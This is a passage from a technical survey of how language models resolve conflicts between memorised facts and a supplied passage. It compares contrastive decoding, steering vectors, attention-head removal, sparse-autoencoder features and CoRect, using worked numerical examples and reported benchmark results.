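For any two tokens, the logarithm of the odds changes along a straight line as $\tau$ rises. Let $\ell_{\text{prior}}$ be the log-odds of Lyon against Paris without the passage and $\ell_{\text{ctx}}$ the log-odds with it. Then

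$$\ell(\tau) = (1-\tau)\,\ell_{\text{prior}} + \tau\,\ell_{\text{ctx}}, \qquad \tau^{*} = \frac{\ell_{\text{prior}}}{\ell_{\text{prior}} - \ell_{\text{ctx}}}$$

where $\tau^{*}$ is the *reversal threshold*, the point at which the preference switches. In the example, $\ell_{\text{prior}} = -2.20$ and $\ell_{\text{ctx}} = -0.41$, which puts the threshold at about 1.23.

| $\tau$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.23 | 1.5 | 2 |
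|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of Lyon | 10% | 21% | 40% | 50% | 62% | 80% |

Interpolated log-odds always lie between the values from the two runs, but extrapolated log-odds can fall outside that range. Jiang and colleagues prove that extrapolation is the best solution to a trade-off between staying close to $p_{\text{ctx}}$ and moving away from $p_{\text{prior}}$. At $\tau = 2$, distance from $p_{\text{prior}}$ counts half as much as closeness to $p_{\text{ctx}}$. Neither quantity measures whether the resulting text is correct or fluent.

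### How four methods set the strength

CAD uses a fixed value of $\alpha$ for each task. Shi and colleagues chose 1 for knowledge conflicts and 0.5 for summaries. Three later methods are designed to adjust the strength of the contrast to the amount of conflict.

*Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces COIECD, which sorts tokens by whether their probability falls within an expected range. With the published setting of $\alpha = 1$, tokens inside the range keep their ordinary probability given the passage ($\tau = 1$) and those outside it get CAD's score ($\tau = 2$), so a single step can use both values of $\tau$.

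The model's uncertainty without the passage does not affect the range, although Yuan and colleagues meant it to. It is a single number for the whole vocabulary, so it cancels in the formula's softmax. Apart from some extremely unlikely tokens, the formula contrasts only those more than a quarter as likely as the leading token, and only if there are at least two of them. Paris at 0.6 and Lyon at 0.4 both qualify, so COIECD gives the same result as CAD. If the run with the passage gave Paris 0.85 and Lyon 0.15, only Paris would qualify, and COIECD would leave the order unchanged.

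*AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) sets $\alpha$ at each token to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no tokens in common. In the example, the divergence is only 0.09, which raises Lyon to 44%, so greedy decoding still answers Paris. Both runs favour Paris, which keeps the divergence small but also means that Lyon needs a larger $\alpha$ to overtake it. For long answers, *AdaCAD* imposes a minimum $\alpha$ of 0.3, which would have been enough to change the answer to Lyon here.

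In tests with Llama3-8B, CAD raised exact match on NQ-Swap from 47.8% to 77.9%, while AdaCAD raised it to 62.3%. But on TriviaQA, whose passages usually support the right answer, CAD cut the score from 85.7% to 40.2%, while AdaCAD kept it at 82.5%.

CoCoA (Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal, 2025) combines three signals into a weight between 0 and 1: a divergence sensitive to unlikely tokens, the change in the model's uncertainty when it sees the passage, and the top token's lead in the run with the passage. The weight serves as $\tau$, so the published formula only interpolates between the two runs and cannot put Lyon ahead when Paris is more likely in both. With the published settings, the weight in the example is less than 0.001, so the passage has almost no effect. The formula also lowers the weight as conflict rises, although the paper's text describes the opposite.

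According to Jiang and colleagues, the released code instead fixes the weight at 0.5 and adds a separate contrast term, which together give $\tau = 1.5$. This would help explain why CoCoA scored 79.2% on NQ-Swap with Llama3-8B, 31 points above greedy decoding. Interpolation could hardly produce such a gain, since it moves the probabilities back toward the prior.

| Method | $\tau$ in the example | Probability of Lyon |
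|---|---|---|
| CAD, $\alpha = 1$ | 2 | 80% |
| COIECD | 2 for both cities | 80% |
| AdaCAD | 1.09 | 44% |
| CoCoA, published formula | almost 0 | 10% |
| CoCoA, released code | 1.5 | 62% |

Even the placement of the code at 1.5 is uncertain. If that placement is right, the code should match CAD with $\alpha = 0.5$. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, CoCoA and CAD had identical scores with Llama2-13B. But with Qwen2.5-7B, on questions where the prior and the passage were both right, CoCoA scored 30.8% and CAD 60.3%, so something else must have differed between the two set-ups.

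### Do corrections need extrapolation?

Jiang and colleagues define a *correction* as a case where the model prefers the wrong token without the passage and the right token with it. The two log-odds then have opposite signs, so the reversal threshold must lie between 0 and 1. They conclude that the switch to the right answer happens within interpolation.

The conclusion is true by definition, and it leaves out the cases CAD was built for. If the model already prefers the right token at $\tau = 1$, ordinary decoding with the passage is enough. In the worked example, the passage raises Lyon from 10% to 40%, but Paris still leads, so the threshold lies above 1 and interpolation would not put Lyon ahead. The paper is also inconsistent on this point, because its own method, Adaptive Regime Routing, is designed on the assumption that corrections need extrapolation.

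Tao and Agrawal's results raise a similar problem. Their decoder mostly chooses between the two runs and uses contrast only as a fallback, which they found it rarely needed. But their controlled set of helpful passages contained only questions that ordinary decoding with the passage had answered correctly, so contrast had nothing to add. When Lee and colleagues ran this decoder on false passages without such a filter, it gained 0.3 points over ordinary sampling, while CAD gained 7.8.

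Other results show that some thresholds are above 1. Greedy decoding with the passage corresponds to $\tau = 1$ and CAD with $\alpha = 1$ to $\tau = 2$, so the 30-point rise that Wang and colleagues measured on NQ-Swap with Llama3-8B comes from answers that change between those values. Part of the rise may be due to shorter or tidier answers, since Wang and colleagues scored by exact match. Lee and colleagues also used a looser test that counted a free-form answer as right if its F1 was at least 0.5. On this test, CAD corrected 26.0% of the wrong answers on false passages and made 3.1% of the right ones wrong.

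Such cases are a minority with current models. Lee and colleagues measured the log-odds of the passage's answer against the memorised one on NQ-Swap, with and without the passage. Their medians imply a typical threshold of roughly 0.3 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, with the other four models in between. These figures are rough because the calculation treats a whole answer as one token. They are consistent with Kuleshova and colleagues' finding that models of this size already favour the contextual answer in most NQ-Swap cases.

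Jiang and colleagues' benchmark is broader than their definition. Its correction set pairs correct passages with questions that a model got wrong from memory under three phrasings, even if the model still preferred a wrong answer when given the passage. Some thresholds could therefore lie above 1. Even so, raising $\tau$ from 1 to 1.25 lowered exact match for all four base models. Llama3-8B fell from 59.5% to 44.5% and Qwen2.5-7B from 89.5% to 77.5%, while Mistral-7B and Llama2-13B lost about a point each. Many of the wrong priors may have been guesses that the passage easily displaced, leaving little for extrapolation to correct. The losses also suggest that extrapolation does other damage.

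### Running on, stopping early and filler

That damage is easiest to see when the model's prior needs no correction. For each model, Jiang and colleagues' agreement set has 400 questions that the model can answer from memory, each with a passage that confirms the answer. The table gives exact-match scores with greedy decoding, in percent.

| Model | $\tau$ = 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
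| Llama3-8B | 81.8 | 64.8 | 41.5 | 30.5 | 24.5 | 21.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.8 | 82.8 | 83.8 | 73.3 | 47.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.0 | 86.0 | 73.5 | 60.3 | 49.3 | 36.3 |
| Llama2-13B | 94.0 | 93.8 | 92.0 | 85.5 | 78.0 | 72.5 |

Much of the explanation is that extrapolation rescales the stop token, which the model produces to end an answer, along with the rest of the vocabulary. If the passage makes stopping less likely, extrapolation exaggerates the effect and the answer runs on. The answer can also end too soon if the passage makes stopping more likely.

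When asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama3-8B answered "Sudan" at $\tau = 0.75$, but at $\tau = 2$ it went on to copy a sentence from the passage, including an estimate of the number of pyramids. Suppose that after "Sudan" the model would stop with a probability of 0.8 without the passage, but only 0.6 with it, because the passage contains a sentence it could copy. At $\tau = 2$, stopping scores 0.6² / 0.8 = 0.45 and continuing scores 0.4² / 0.2 = 0.8. The model therefore continues, even though stopping was more likely both with and without the passage.

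Qwen2.5-7B cut names short, turning "Greenland shark" into "Greenland" and "Alexander Fleming" into "Alexander". Jiang and colleagues think this happens because the prior strongly favours stop tokens and extrapolation amplifies that preference. But their formula implies that extrapolation should weaken it, because raising the prior to a negative exponent makes the tokens it favours less likely.

A better explanation is that the method penalises the second word of the name because the model can easily predict it without the passage. The question is about a shark, and both runs have already received "Greenland" as part of the answer. Suppose "shark" then has a probability of 0.99 without the passage and 0.9 with it, and stopping has the remaining probability in each case. At $\tau = 2$, "shark" scores 0.9² / 0.99 = 0.82, which is lower than the score for stopping, 0.1² / 0.01 = 1.

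Mistral-7B produced filler, such as rows of underscores, a copyright notice from a website, and the bare word "Instructions:". Dividing by a very small number can give an irrelevant token a high score. If the right answer has a probability of 0.9 both with and without the passage, its score at $\tau = 2$ is 0.9² / 0.9 = 0.9. An underscore with a probability of 1% with the passage and 0.01% without it gets a higher score, 0.01² / 0.0001 = 1. Yuan and colleagues point out that an earlier form of contrastive decoding compared only high-probability words, whereas CAD rescales every word. The earlier restriction would exclude many such tokens.

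The F1 scores at $\tau = 2$ are consistent with these descriptions. Qwen2.5-7B's F1 was 56.2, about 20 points above its exact match, as expected when an answer containing half a name gets partial credit. Mistral-7B's was 27.5, barely above its exact match, because filler shares no words with the answer.

Instruction tuning does not reliably prevent the problem. On the agreement set, CAD with $\alpha = 1$ cut the instruction-tuned Llama3-8B's score from 89.8% to 53.3%. Lee and colleagues saw much milder effects. On unaltered passages, CAD lengthened the average answer from 4.8 to 5.2 tokens in five of their models and slightly shortened it in Mistral-7B. Their prompts asked for "a few words at most" both with and without the passage, which may have kept the stopping probabilities of the two runs similar.

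### Changing what is subtracted

CAD's estimate of the prior depends on the prompt it uses for comparison. Removing the passage also means removing the instruction to use it, so CAD subtracts the effects of two changes at once. Lee and colleagues separated them. One comparison prompt keeps the passage but tells the model to ignore it and answer from its own knowledge. The other keeps the instruction but substitutes a passage from a different question. Their method, factorized contrastive decoding, contrasts the full prompt with both:

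$$s = \ell + \gamma_D(\ell - \ell_D) + \gamma_E(\ell - \ell_E)$$

Here $\ell$ is a token's log-probability under the full prompt, $\ell_D$ its log-probability with the opposite instruction, and $\ell_E$ its log-probability with the unrelated passage. They set $\gamma_D$ to 1 and $\gamma_E$ to 0.5.

Replacing the passage affected the model's predictions far more than reversing the instruction did. On NQ-Swap, it shifted the log-odds between the two answers about seven times as much. Reversing the instruction mattered mainly when the passage contradicted the prior, so a strong contrast with the reversed-instruction prompt does less harm when the passage and the prior agree.

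The combined method gained 7.2 points on false passages, nearly as much as CAD, and 0.8 points on unaltered ones, where CAD lost 2.1. On unaltered passages, it changed 3.7% of the right answers to wrong ones, compared with 7.1% for CAD. For example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked who plays Zooey in the film *I Love You, Man*, with a passage that listed "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". With CAD, it answered "Zooey Rice". Rashida Jones was already a likely answer without the passage, so CAD penalised her name. The combined method kept the right answer.

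The prior that these methods subtract is sometimes weak. When Lee and colleagues asked the NQ-Swap questions without a passage, the models' answers had an average F1 of only 24.4 against the original answers. The combined method gained 10.3 points on questions whose original answer a model had memorized and 6.7 points on the rest, so part of its benefit comes from strengthening the passage's influence where there was no correct memory to suppress. It needs three model runs per token and takes 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling.

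## How do hidden-state interventions weaken the prior?

Hidden-state interventions, unlike contrastive decoding, act before the network computes the logits, so every later layer works from the altered state. Researchers must first find a part of the computation that affects whether the model uses the passage or its prior. They have found candidates among directions in the hidden state, attention heads, feed-forward layers and learned features.

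Most of the methods remove something, add something or do both. Let $h$ be a hidden state and $u$ a direction, written as a vector of length 1. The dot product $u \cdot h$ gives the amount of $u$ in the state. The basic operations are

$$\text{remove: } h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u \qquad \text{add: } h' = h + m\,v \qquad \text{replace: } h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + c\,u$$

Removal subtracts whatever amount of $u$ the state contains, so it doesn't change a state with no $u$. Addition shifts every state by the same vector $v$, scaled by the multiplier $m$, whether or not there is a conflict. Replacement sets the amount of $u$ to a chosen value $c$. For attention heads and feed-forward layers, the equivalent is scaling their outputs down or up.

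### Steering vectors

To make a steering vector, researchers usually run the model on two sets of prompts, average each set's hidden states at one layer, and subtract one average from the other. *ContextFocus* (Anand, Somasundaram et al., 2026) made its vector from 1,501 NQ-Swap questions, each used in two prompts. One prompt contained an instruction to rely on the passage, followed by the passage and the question. The other contained only the question. It used the hidden states at the last prompt token and drew the instruction at random from 20 wordings so that the vector would not depend on any one of them.

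The researchers tried every layer on 200 other questions and kept the one that produced the most answers from the passage. This was layer 13 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 11 in Mistral-7B and layer 32 in Llama-3.1-70B. As the model writes its answer, the software adds the vector, multiplied by two, at that layer. Larger multipliers noticeably damaged the text.

The published formula applies the vector only at positions after the prompt. The model predicts the first token of the answer from the last prompt position, so the vector can affect the answer only from the second token onward. This is not a problem when the model replies in a full sentence, as Anand and colleagues asked it to. But in the capital-city example, the first token after "A:" is the city itself, so the model would already have answered Paris before the vector could have any effect.

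Without the vector, Llama-3.1-8B often found the passage's answer but rejected it. For example, when a passage credited John Williams with the music for the film *Titanic*, the model replied that the composer was James Horner and that the passage was wrong. With the vector, it answered Williams. On ConFiQA, the vector halved Llama's average response length from 31.2 to 15.6 tokens, which is consistent with the model no longer adding such corrections. Mistral's average fell only from 27.1 to 24.9 tokens.

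Anand and colleagues also separated the effect of the passage from that of the instruction. The table shows the percentage of Llama-3.1-8B's NQ-Swap responses that contained each answer.

| Vector added | Passage's answer | Original answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 22.8 |
| Effect of the passage | 67.0 | 11.4 |
| Effect of the instruction | 64.0 | 18.1 |
| Effect of both | 75.4 | 8.0 |

The vector that contrasts the passage and the instruction jointly is exactly the sum of the two separate vectors. It gained 19.9 points, close to the sum of their gains of 11.5 and 8.5. This suggests two largely independent effects rather than a joint one, although the paper concludes that contrasting the passage and the instruction jointly is critical.

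The passage vector might also encode only that the prompt contains a passage, regardless of what the passage says. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this for a similar vector, the "knowledge selection direction", in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*. They kept questions that a model answered correctly in five phrasings without a passage, but answered incorrectly when a passage stated the false answer. To compute the vector, they subtracted the average hidden state with the passage from the average without it. Adding the vector with a positive coefficient therefore pushes the model toward its prior, while a negative coefficient pushes it toward the passage.

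Lou and colleagues chose the layer where the angle between the two averages was widest, instead of choosing it by test scores. They excluded the final layer because its state may already reflect the chosen output. This gave layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 21 in Qwen3-8B, and layer 16 in both Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They changed only the hidden state at the last prompt token, so their vector, unlike the one in ContextFocus, can affect the first token of the answer.

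On NQ-Swap, adding the vector with a negative coefficient raised the share of passage answers from 36.7% to 56.0% in Qwen3-8B, but only from 49.4% to 55.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. A positive coefficient raised the share of memorised answers from 32.8% to 80.9% in Gemma-2-9B. The method adds the vector after both the attention and feed-forward modules, but this may not be the best place. Adding it between them gave more passage answers in Llama and Mistral but fewer in Qwen and Gemma.

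The researchers made two control vectors in the same way, one from passages that supported the right answer and one from irrelevant passages. If the original vector encoded only the presence of a passage, all three should work equally well. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of responses that used the intended source. MacNoise contains questions with altered retrieved passages, and CounterFact contains short false statements.

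| Test set and direction of push | Conflicting passages | Supporting passages | Irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict, toward the prior | +70.6 | +56.7 | +58.1 |
| MacNoise, toward the prior | +27.3 | +20.9 | +15.9 |
| MemoTrap, toward the prior | +17.0 | +4.6 | +8.2 |
| CounterFact, toward the prior | +18.4 | +10.1 | +13.1 |
| ParaConflict, toward the passage | +14.8 | +2.7 | +1.5 |
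| MacNoise, toward the passage | +17.1 | +3.8 | +6.6 |
| MemoTrap, toward the passage | +27.3 | +20.2 | +17.8 |
| CounterFact, toward the passage | +3.3 | −3.2 | −5.7 |

The vector from conflicting passages did best in every row, so it captures more than the presence of a passage. It also captures that presence, since the three vectors point in similar directions (cosine similarities of 0.87 to 0.90) and even the vector from irrelevant passages produced about half or more of the effect toward the prior on all four sets. A push toward the prior may therefore work partly by making the state resemble one with no passage in the prompt. The conflict itself mattered much more for pushes toward the passage, except on MemoTrap.

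### One dimension for choosing the source

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) avoided this ambiguity in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* by using pairs of prompts with the same passage and question, differing only in an instruction to follow or ignore the passage. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples so that it reliably obeyed both instructions.

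They then copied the outputs of attention modules at the last prompt token from one run into the other. Copying the outputs from layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer from one source to the other. At layer 16, they trained a single direction $u$, keeping the model's weights frozen, so that swapping only the component along $u$ between the two runs would also swap the answers.

They removed the instruction from the prompt and set the amount of $u$ to +6 to make the model answer from the passage, or −6 to make it answer from its prior. They counted a question as correct only if the model answered correctly under both settings. The fine-tuned model scored 83%, compared with 95% with the written instruction. The same direction gave the original instruct model a score of 73%, much better than it did with the written instruction. The base model, which isn't trained to follow instructions,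 scored 0% with no examples in the prompt but did well with ten.

Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They also found that, among differently trained versions of Llama, those better at the task separated the two instructions more widely along $u$ (correlation 0.91).

In the fine-tuned Llama model, the passage's answer had a low probability until after layer 24, and the researchers could not transfer either answer between runs without including that layer. They suggest that layer 24 loads the answer from one source or the other, depending on a value set by earlier layers. If so, changing $u$ at layer 16 changes which answer the later layers retrieve, rather than weakening Paris or adding support for Lyon.

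The explanation is still a hypothesis, since the method used to read intermediate layers, like the logit lens, may miss information. The direction also worked less well when the passage did not state the answer. In the arithmetic tests, for example, a prompt might state that 5 + 1 = 8 and then ask for (5 + 1)/2.

### Attention heads

Attention is the only route from the passage to the answer position, so some researchers have looked for individual heads that carry one answer or the other. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) began with GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, and blocked attention from the answer position to particular words in prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome".

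When the model was going to answer Paris, blocking attention to "Rome" in the middle and late layers made Paris more likely, as expected. Blocking attention to "France" in the same sentence made Paris less likely. The false sentence therefore partly supported the memorised answer, because the model was using the country's name to retrieve the stored capital. Jin and colleagues call the later heads that retrieve stored facts *memory heads* and those that copy from the passage *context heads*.

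Their method, PH3, scores attention heads using path patching, which replaces one head's output with its output from another prompt and measures the effect on the prediction while limiting interference from other heads. PH3 then removes the heads that favour the unwanted source, which can be either the passage or the model's memory. On capital-city questions, averaged over eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, removing the heads that favour memory raised the share of answers that came from the passage from 50.3% to 88.8%. Removing the heads that favour the passage raised the share of memorised answers from 49.7% to 93.7%.

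The model does not always retrieve the memorised answer in the same way. When Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL one true sentence and one false one, it chose the true answer 97.6% of the time, but it copied that answer from the true sentence instead of retrieving it from the country's name. Removing memory heads would probably do little in that case.

Li and colleagues found a related problem when they disabled several heads at once. They wanted to raise the probability of the memorised answer in Gemma-2b when a coherent paragraph contradicted it. Disabling the most useful head raised the probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and disabling the top three raised it to 0.24. Disabling the top ten raised it only to 0.14, although each of the ten had helped by itself. This is probably because disabling an early head changes the input to later heads, which may then behave differently.

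Their method, JuICE ("Just Run Twice"), addresses each problem. Since some heads switch roles between single-sentence and paragraph conflicts, it scores every head on several types of conflict and discards any that does harm on one of them. It then keeps a small number, such as five. This selection needs only four examples, while the original PH3 uses 200.

To stop the changes interfering with one another, JuICE runs the model once without intervention and saves the outputs of the chosen heads. In a second run, it adds scaled copies of those outputs:

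$$o'_{\text{head}} = o_{\text{second run}} + s \cdot o_{\text{first run}}$$

A positive $s$ strengthens what the head contributed in the first run, and a negative $s$ counteracts it.

Li and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a toy model that has two layers with one head each. The second head can copy a word from the prompt or recall a stored fact, but it can copy only by using the first head's output. To make the model recall the fact, a method like PH3 removes both heads, because both seem to promote copying. But without the first head, the second recalls the fact, so removing it deletes the answer the method was meant to promote. JuICE subtracts what the second head contributed in the first run, which was the copied word, and leaves its new output in place.

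Running the model twice also helped when the aim was to follow the passage. Without intervention, Llama-2-7B gave the passage's answer in an average of 34.9% of cases across five test sets. This rose to 48.6% with a one-run version of JuICE and 66.6% with the full method. PH3 reached 51.9% when it selected heads using 200 examples, but only 37.1% with four.

### Feed-forward layers

Jeripity Venkata describes two failures that earlier research has linked to answers from memory. Attention heads may fail to retain what they copied from the passage, or feed-forward modules may overwrite it. ParamMute, a 2025 method, addresses the overwriting by scaling down the output of feed-forward layers that are unusually active when the model's answer contradicts the passage. A separate step then calibrates the model toward the passage. Ma and colleagues' CoRect also targets feed-forward layers.

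A layer may be active during such answers without causing them, since other parts of the network could have started the recall. To show that a layer promotes the prior, researchers have to change its output and see whether the answer changes. They also have to test each step separately, because any gain from the full method could come from the calibration step.

Experiments that disable whole modules have had mixed results. In GPT-2 XL, Jin and colleagues found that disabling feed-forward modules in the early layers greatly affected the answer, but disabling those in the late layers had little or no effect. In the later layers, the attention modules' output matched the model's final answer far more often than the feed-forward modules' output. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that deep feed-forward layers overwrite the passage, although GPT-2 XL is much older and smaller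 than the models in which Ma and colleagues saw signs of such overwriting.

Li and colleagues' results with Gemma-2b suggest that damping can strengthen the prior. When a coherent paragraph contradicted the prior, disabling almost any attention or feed-forward module made the memorised answer more likely. With a single contradicting sentence, disabling a module could make that answer more or less likely. A method that damps feed-forward layers to favour the passage therefore has to choose them carefully, and layers chosen for one type of passage may not suit another.

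### Sparse-autoencoder features

A single number in a hidden state usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that re-expresses the state as a combination of a few *features* from a much larger set, in the hope that each has a single meaning. It first computes an activation for every feature and then reconstructs the state from them:

$$z = f(h W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad h \approx z W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

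Here $f$ sets most activations to zero. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in the hidden state, so adding that row to the hidden state strengthens the feature. The SAEs in this research have about 131,000 features per layer.

SpARE, an earlier method, ranks and selects features by mutual information, which here measures how much a feature's activation at the last prompt token reveals about whether the answer will come from the passage. It then adds the selected features linked to passage answers and removes those linked to memorised ones. It acts on several layers, such as 13 to 16 in Llama-3-8B.

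Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, found that many of the features SpARE selects contribute little. They strengthened one feature at a time in Gemma-2-9B on 200 development questions. In layers 30 and 31, some single features corrected more answers than the whole set selected for the same layer. The most useful feature in layer 30 ranked rather low by mutual information.

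Their key-path method, published in September 2026, therefore tests how features affect one another. It starts with the ten highest-ranked features linked to passage answers in each of 10 to 19 layers. It strengthens each feature in turn and records the five features whose activation rises most in the same layer and in each later one. Features that many others activate become candidates. The method then finds the layer with the most effective candidate and keeps the best candidates from that layer and earlier ones. The final set contains 8 to 15 features, in layers 23 to 28 of Gemma-2-9B and 15 to 18 of Llama-3-8B.

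Recording the interactions took only ten questions and just under four hours on one graphics processor. The initial ranking needed more data, with 200 examples of each behaviour from NQ-Swap and 1,000 of each from MacNoise.

The software adds the chosen features at the last prompt token and removes none. Zhang and colleagues also tried removing features, but found this less effective and harder to control. They tested the method on questions that the model had answered from memory despite the passage. On these questions in NQ-Swap, Gemma-2-9B gave the passage's answer 79.3% of the time with the key-path method and 69.5% with SpARE. This difference is only indirect evidence that adding features works better than removing them, because the two methods also choose different features.

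### Removal and addition compared

| Method | What it removes | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ContextFocus | Nothing | A fixed vector toward the passage |
| Knowledge selection direction | Nothing | A fixed vector toward either source |
| Context-sensitivity subspace | The current amount of one direction | A chosen amount of the same direction |
| PH3 | Whole attention heads | Nothing |
| JuICE | Some heads' first-run outputs | Other heads' first-run outputs |
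| ParamMute | Part of the output of selected feed-forward layers | A calibration toward the passage |
| SpARE | Features linked to memorised answers | Features linked to passage answers |
| Key-path method | Nothing | 8 to 15 features linked to passage answers |

Knowing that an intervention adds a vector or removes a head is not enough to tell how it affects the prior. Adding a vector can lower the logit for Paris if the vector, or something later layers compute from it, points away from Paris. Removing a head can reduce support for Lyon as well as Paris.

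A vector averaged over many questions is unlikely to oppose one particular answer directly. ContextFocus averages over 1,501 questions with many different answers, so the parts of the vector specific to each answer should largely cancel out. Any effect on Paris must therefore come mostly from how later layers respond to the vector.

### Weakened or outvoted?

An intervention that changes an answer from Paris to Lyon may have lowered the logit for Paris or only raised the logit for Lyon. Suppose the logits are again 12 for Paris, 11 for Lyon and 9 for Marseille, and the passage does not mention Marseille.

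| Change | Paris | Lyon | Marseille | Odds of Paris over Marseille |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 26% | 4% | 20 to 1 |
| Lower Paris by 3 | 11% | 79% | 11% | 1 to 1 |
| Raise Lyon by 3 | 12% | 88% | 1% | 20 to 1 |

The probability of Paris falls by almost the same amount either way, so we can't use it to tell the two effects apart. We can instead use the odds of Paris over an unrelated answer, which change only if Paris itself has become weaker relative to that answer. Kuleshova and colleagues tracked an unrelated wrong answer for this kind of comparison.

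The main results for the methods above instead measure how often each source's answer appears. For example, either explanation could account for the drop in original answers under ContextFocus.

Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Simulated Adoption*, examined what happens to the right answer when a prompt misleads a model. They tested three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on 300 questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two sets of exam questions. They kept cases in which the model answered correctly at first but switched when the prompt presented a wrong answer as fact. For each case, they subtracted the last token's hidden state under the original prompt from its hidden state under the misleading one. ContextFocus builds its vector from the same kind of difference, but averages it over questions.

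The average cosine between this difference and the right answer's row in the unembedding matrix was −0.06 for Llama-3.1-8B, −0.12 for Qwen-3-4B and −0.15 for GLM-4-9B. The two were therefore nearly at right angles, whereas directly subtracting the right answer would give a cosine of −1. Yet the right answer's logit fell sharply, mostly in the last fifth of the layers, while the length of the hidden state changed by only a few per cent. Zhang and Lin conclude that the prompt rotates the state away from the right answer without erasing it, and they call this *simulated adoption*.

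Their measurements do not rule out that the prompt weakened the right answer, because even a small negative cosine can lower a logit a lot. Suppose the difference is as long as the original state, the state's length stays the same, and the right answer's row has a length of 50. With a cosine of −0.1, the logit falls by 50 × 0.1 = 5, which divides the odds against a token with an unchanged logit by about 150. The logit would stay the same only if the cosine were zero.

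Zhang and Lin's regression supports this reading. In Qwen and GLM, the cosine accounted for about 90% of the variation in how far the logit fell, so the right answer was weaker at the output. Information about it may have survived elsewhere in the state, but comparing the state with a single row of the unembedding matrix cannot show whether it did. The questions are also multiple-choice, so if the models replied with a letter, that row represented the letter rather than the fact.

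Several findings suggest that steering mainly makes the model rely more on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that their most important features in Gemma-2-9B increased later attention to the answer's words in the passage. Lou and colleagues applied their steering direction from NQ-Swap to tasks that usually have no memorised answer to suppress. On LoCoMo-Plus, which tests the use of details from earlier in a long conversation, Qwen3-8B improved from 28.2% to 45.4%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions about format and length, their four models gained 1.3 to 4.3 points.

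At intermediate steering strengths, the memorised answer can still appear in the output. Lou and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B how many episodes the fourth season of *The Flash* had, with a passage that gave the number as 360. Without steering, the model answered 23. With moderate steering toward the passage, it mentioned both numbers but still answered 23, and with stronger steering it answered 360.

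PH3 gives better evidence that an intervention can weaken the prior itself, because it removes the model's memory heads and adds nothing. If the model then switches to the passage's answer, the gap between the two answers must have changed because those heads no longer contribute to it, directly or through later layers. Some of the change could still come from later heads that behave differently when their input changes, as in Li and colleagues' toy model.

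Another test is to apply the intervention without the passage. Lou and colleagues did this with questions that Llama-3.1-8B could answer from memory. When the vector pushed toward the passage, the model still answered 85.5% to 91.7% of questions correctly across four datasets, so most of the stored facts remained usable. When the vector pushed toward the prior, which should have helped, accuracy ranged from 80.8% to 98.0% and was lower than with the opposite push on three of the four datasets. At least some of the lost answers therefore seem to reflect general disruption of the hidden state, not a weaker prior.

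## When does removing the prior become overriding it?

The CoRect method, which Ma and colleagues published in February 2026, is a borderline case between suppressing a prior and overriding it. It identifies feed-forward layers that lower the score of the passage's answer and reverses the reduction by an amount set by a single number, $\alpha$. Above a certain value of $\alpha$, the reduction is fully reversed and the method starts adding support for that answer.

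### How CoRect picks an answer

CoRect first needs a token whose score it should protect. At each step the software runs the model on the full prompt and again on the instruction alone, without the passage or the question. It applies the logit lens to the last $k$ layers of both runs and averages how much the full prompt raises each token's log-probability:

$$S_{\text{info}}(v) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{l=L-k+1}^{L}\Big[\log p_l^{\text{full}}(v) - \log p_l^{\text{null}}(v)\Big]$$

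The highest-scoring tokens become candidates. For each one, the software adds up the last layer's attention to the places where that token occurs in the passage, averaged over the attention heads. It rescales both scores and picks the token with the highest total:

$$t^* = \arg\max_v \big[S_{\text{info}}(v) + \lambda\, S_{\text{attn}}(v)\big]$$

For most question answering, Ma and colleagues set $k$ to 10 and $\lambda$ to 1.

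CoRect relies on the attention score to exclude answers that the question alone makes likely. Unlike CAD's comparison run, CoRect's second run drops the question, so any increase in a token's probability due to the question counts as a gain. "What is the capital of France?" makes Paris more likely, so Paris can score well on $S_{\text{info}}$ even when the passage gives Lyon as the capital. Its attention score is zero only because the passage never mentions Paris. If the passage were "Lyon has replaced Paris as the capital", CoRect could pick Paris and strengthen the prior.

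### Cancelling and promoting

Let $w$ be the chosen token's row in the unembedding matrix and $u_l$ the output of the feed-forward module at layer $l$. The dot product $u_l \cdot w$ approximates what that layer contributes to the token's logit. CoRect selects every layer where this product is negative and adds a patch to its output:

$$\phi_l = -\alpha\,\frac{u_l \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

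The layer's contribution then becomes $(1-\alpha)(u_l \cdot w)$. It shrinks as $\alpha$ rises from 0, vanishes at 1 and turns positive above 1.

Suppose CoRect has picked Lyon, whose logit is 2 lower than Paris's, and two layers contribute −2 and −1 to Lyon's logit. The probabilities below are calculated over these two cities only.

| $\alpha$ | Contributions to Lyon | Lyon's lead over Paris | Probability of Lyon |
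|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 and −1 | −2 | 12% |
| 0.5 | −1 and −0.5 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 2 and 1 | 4 | 98% |

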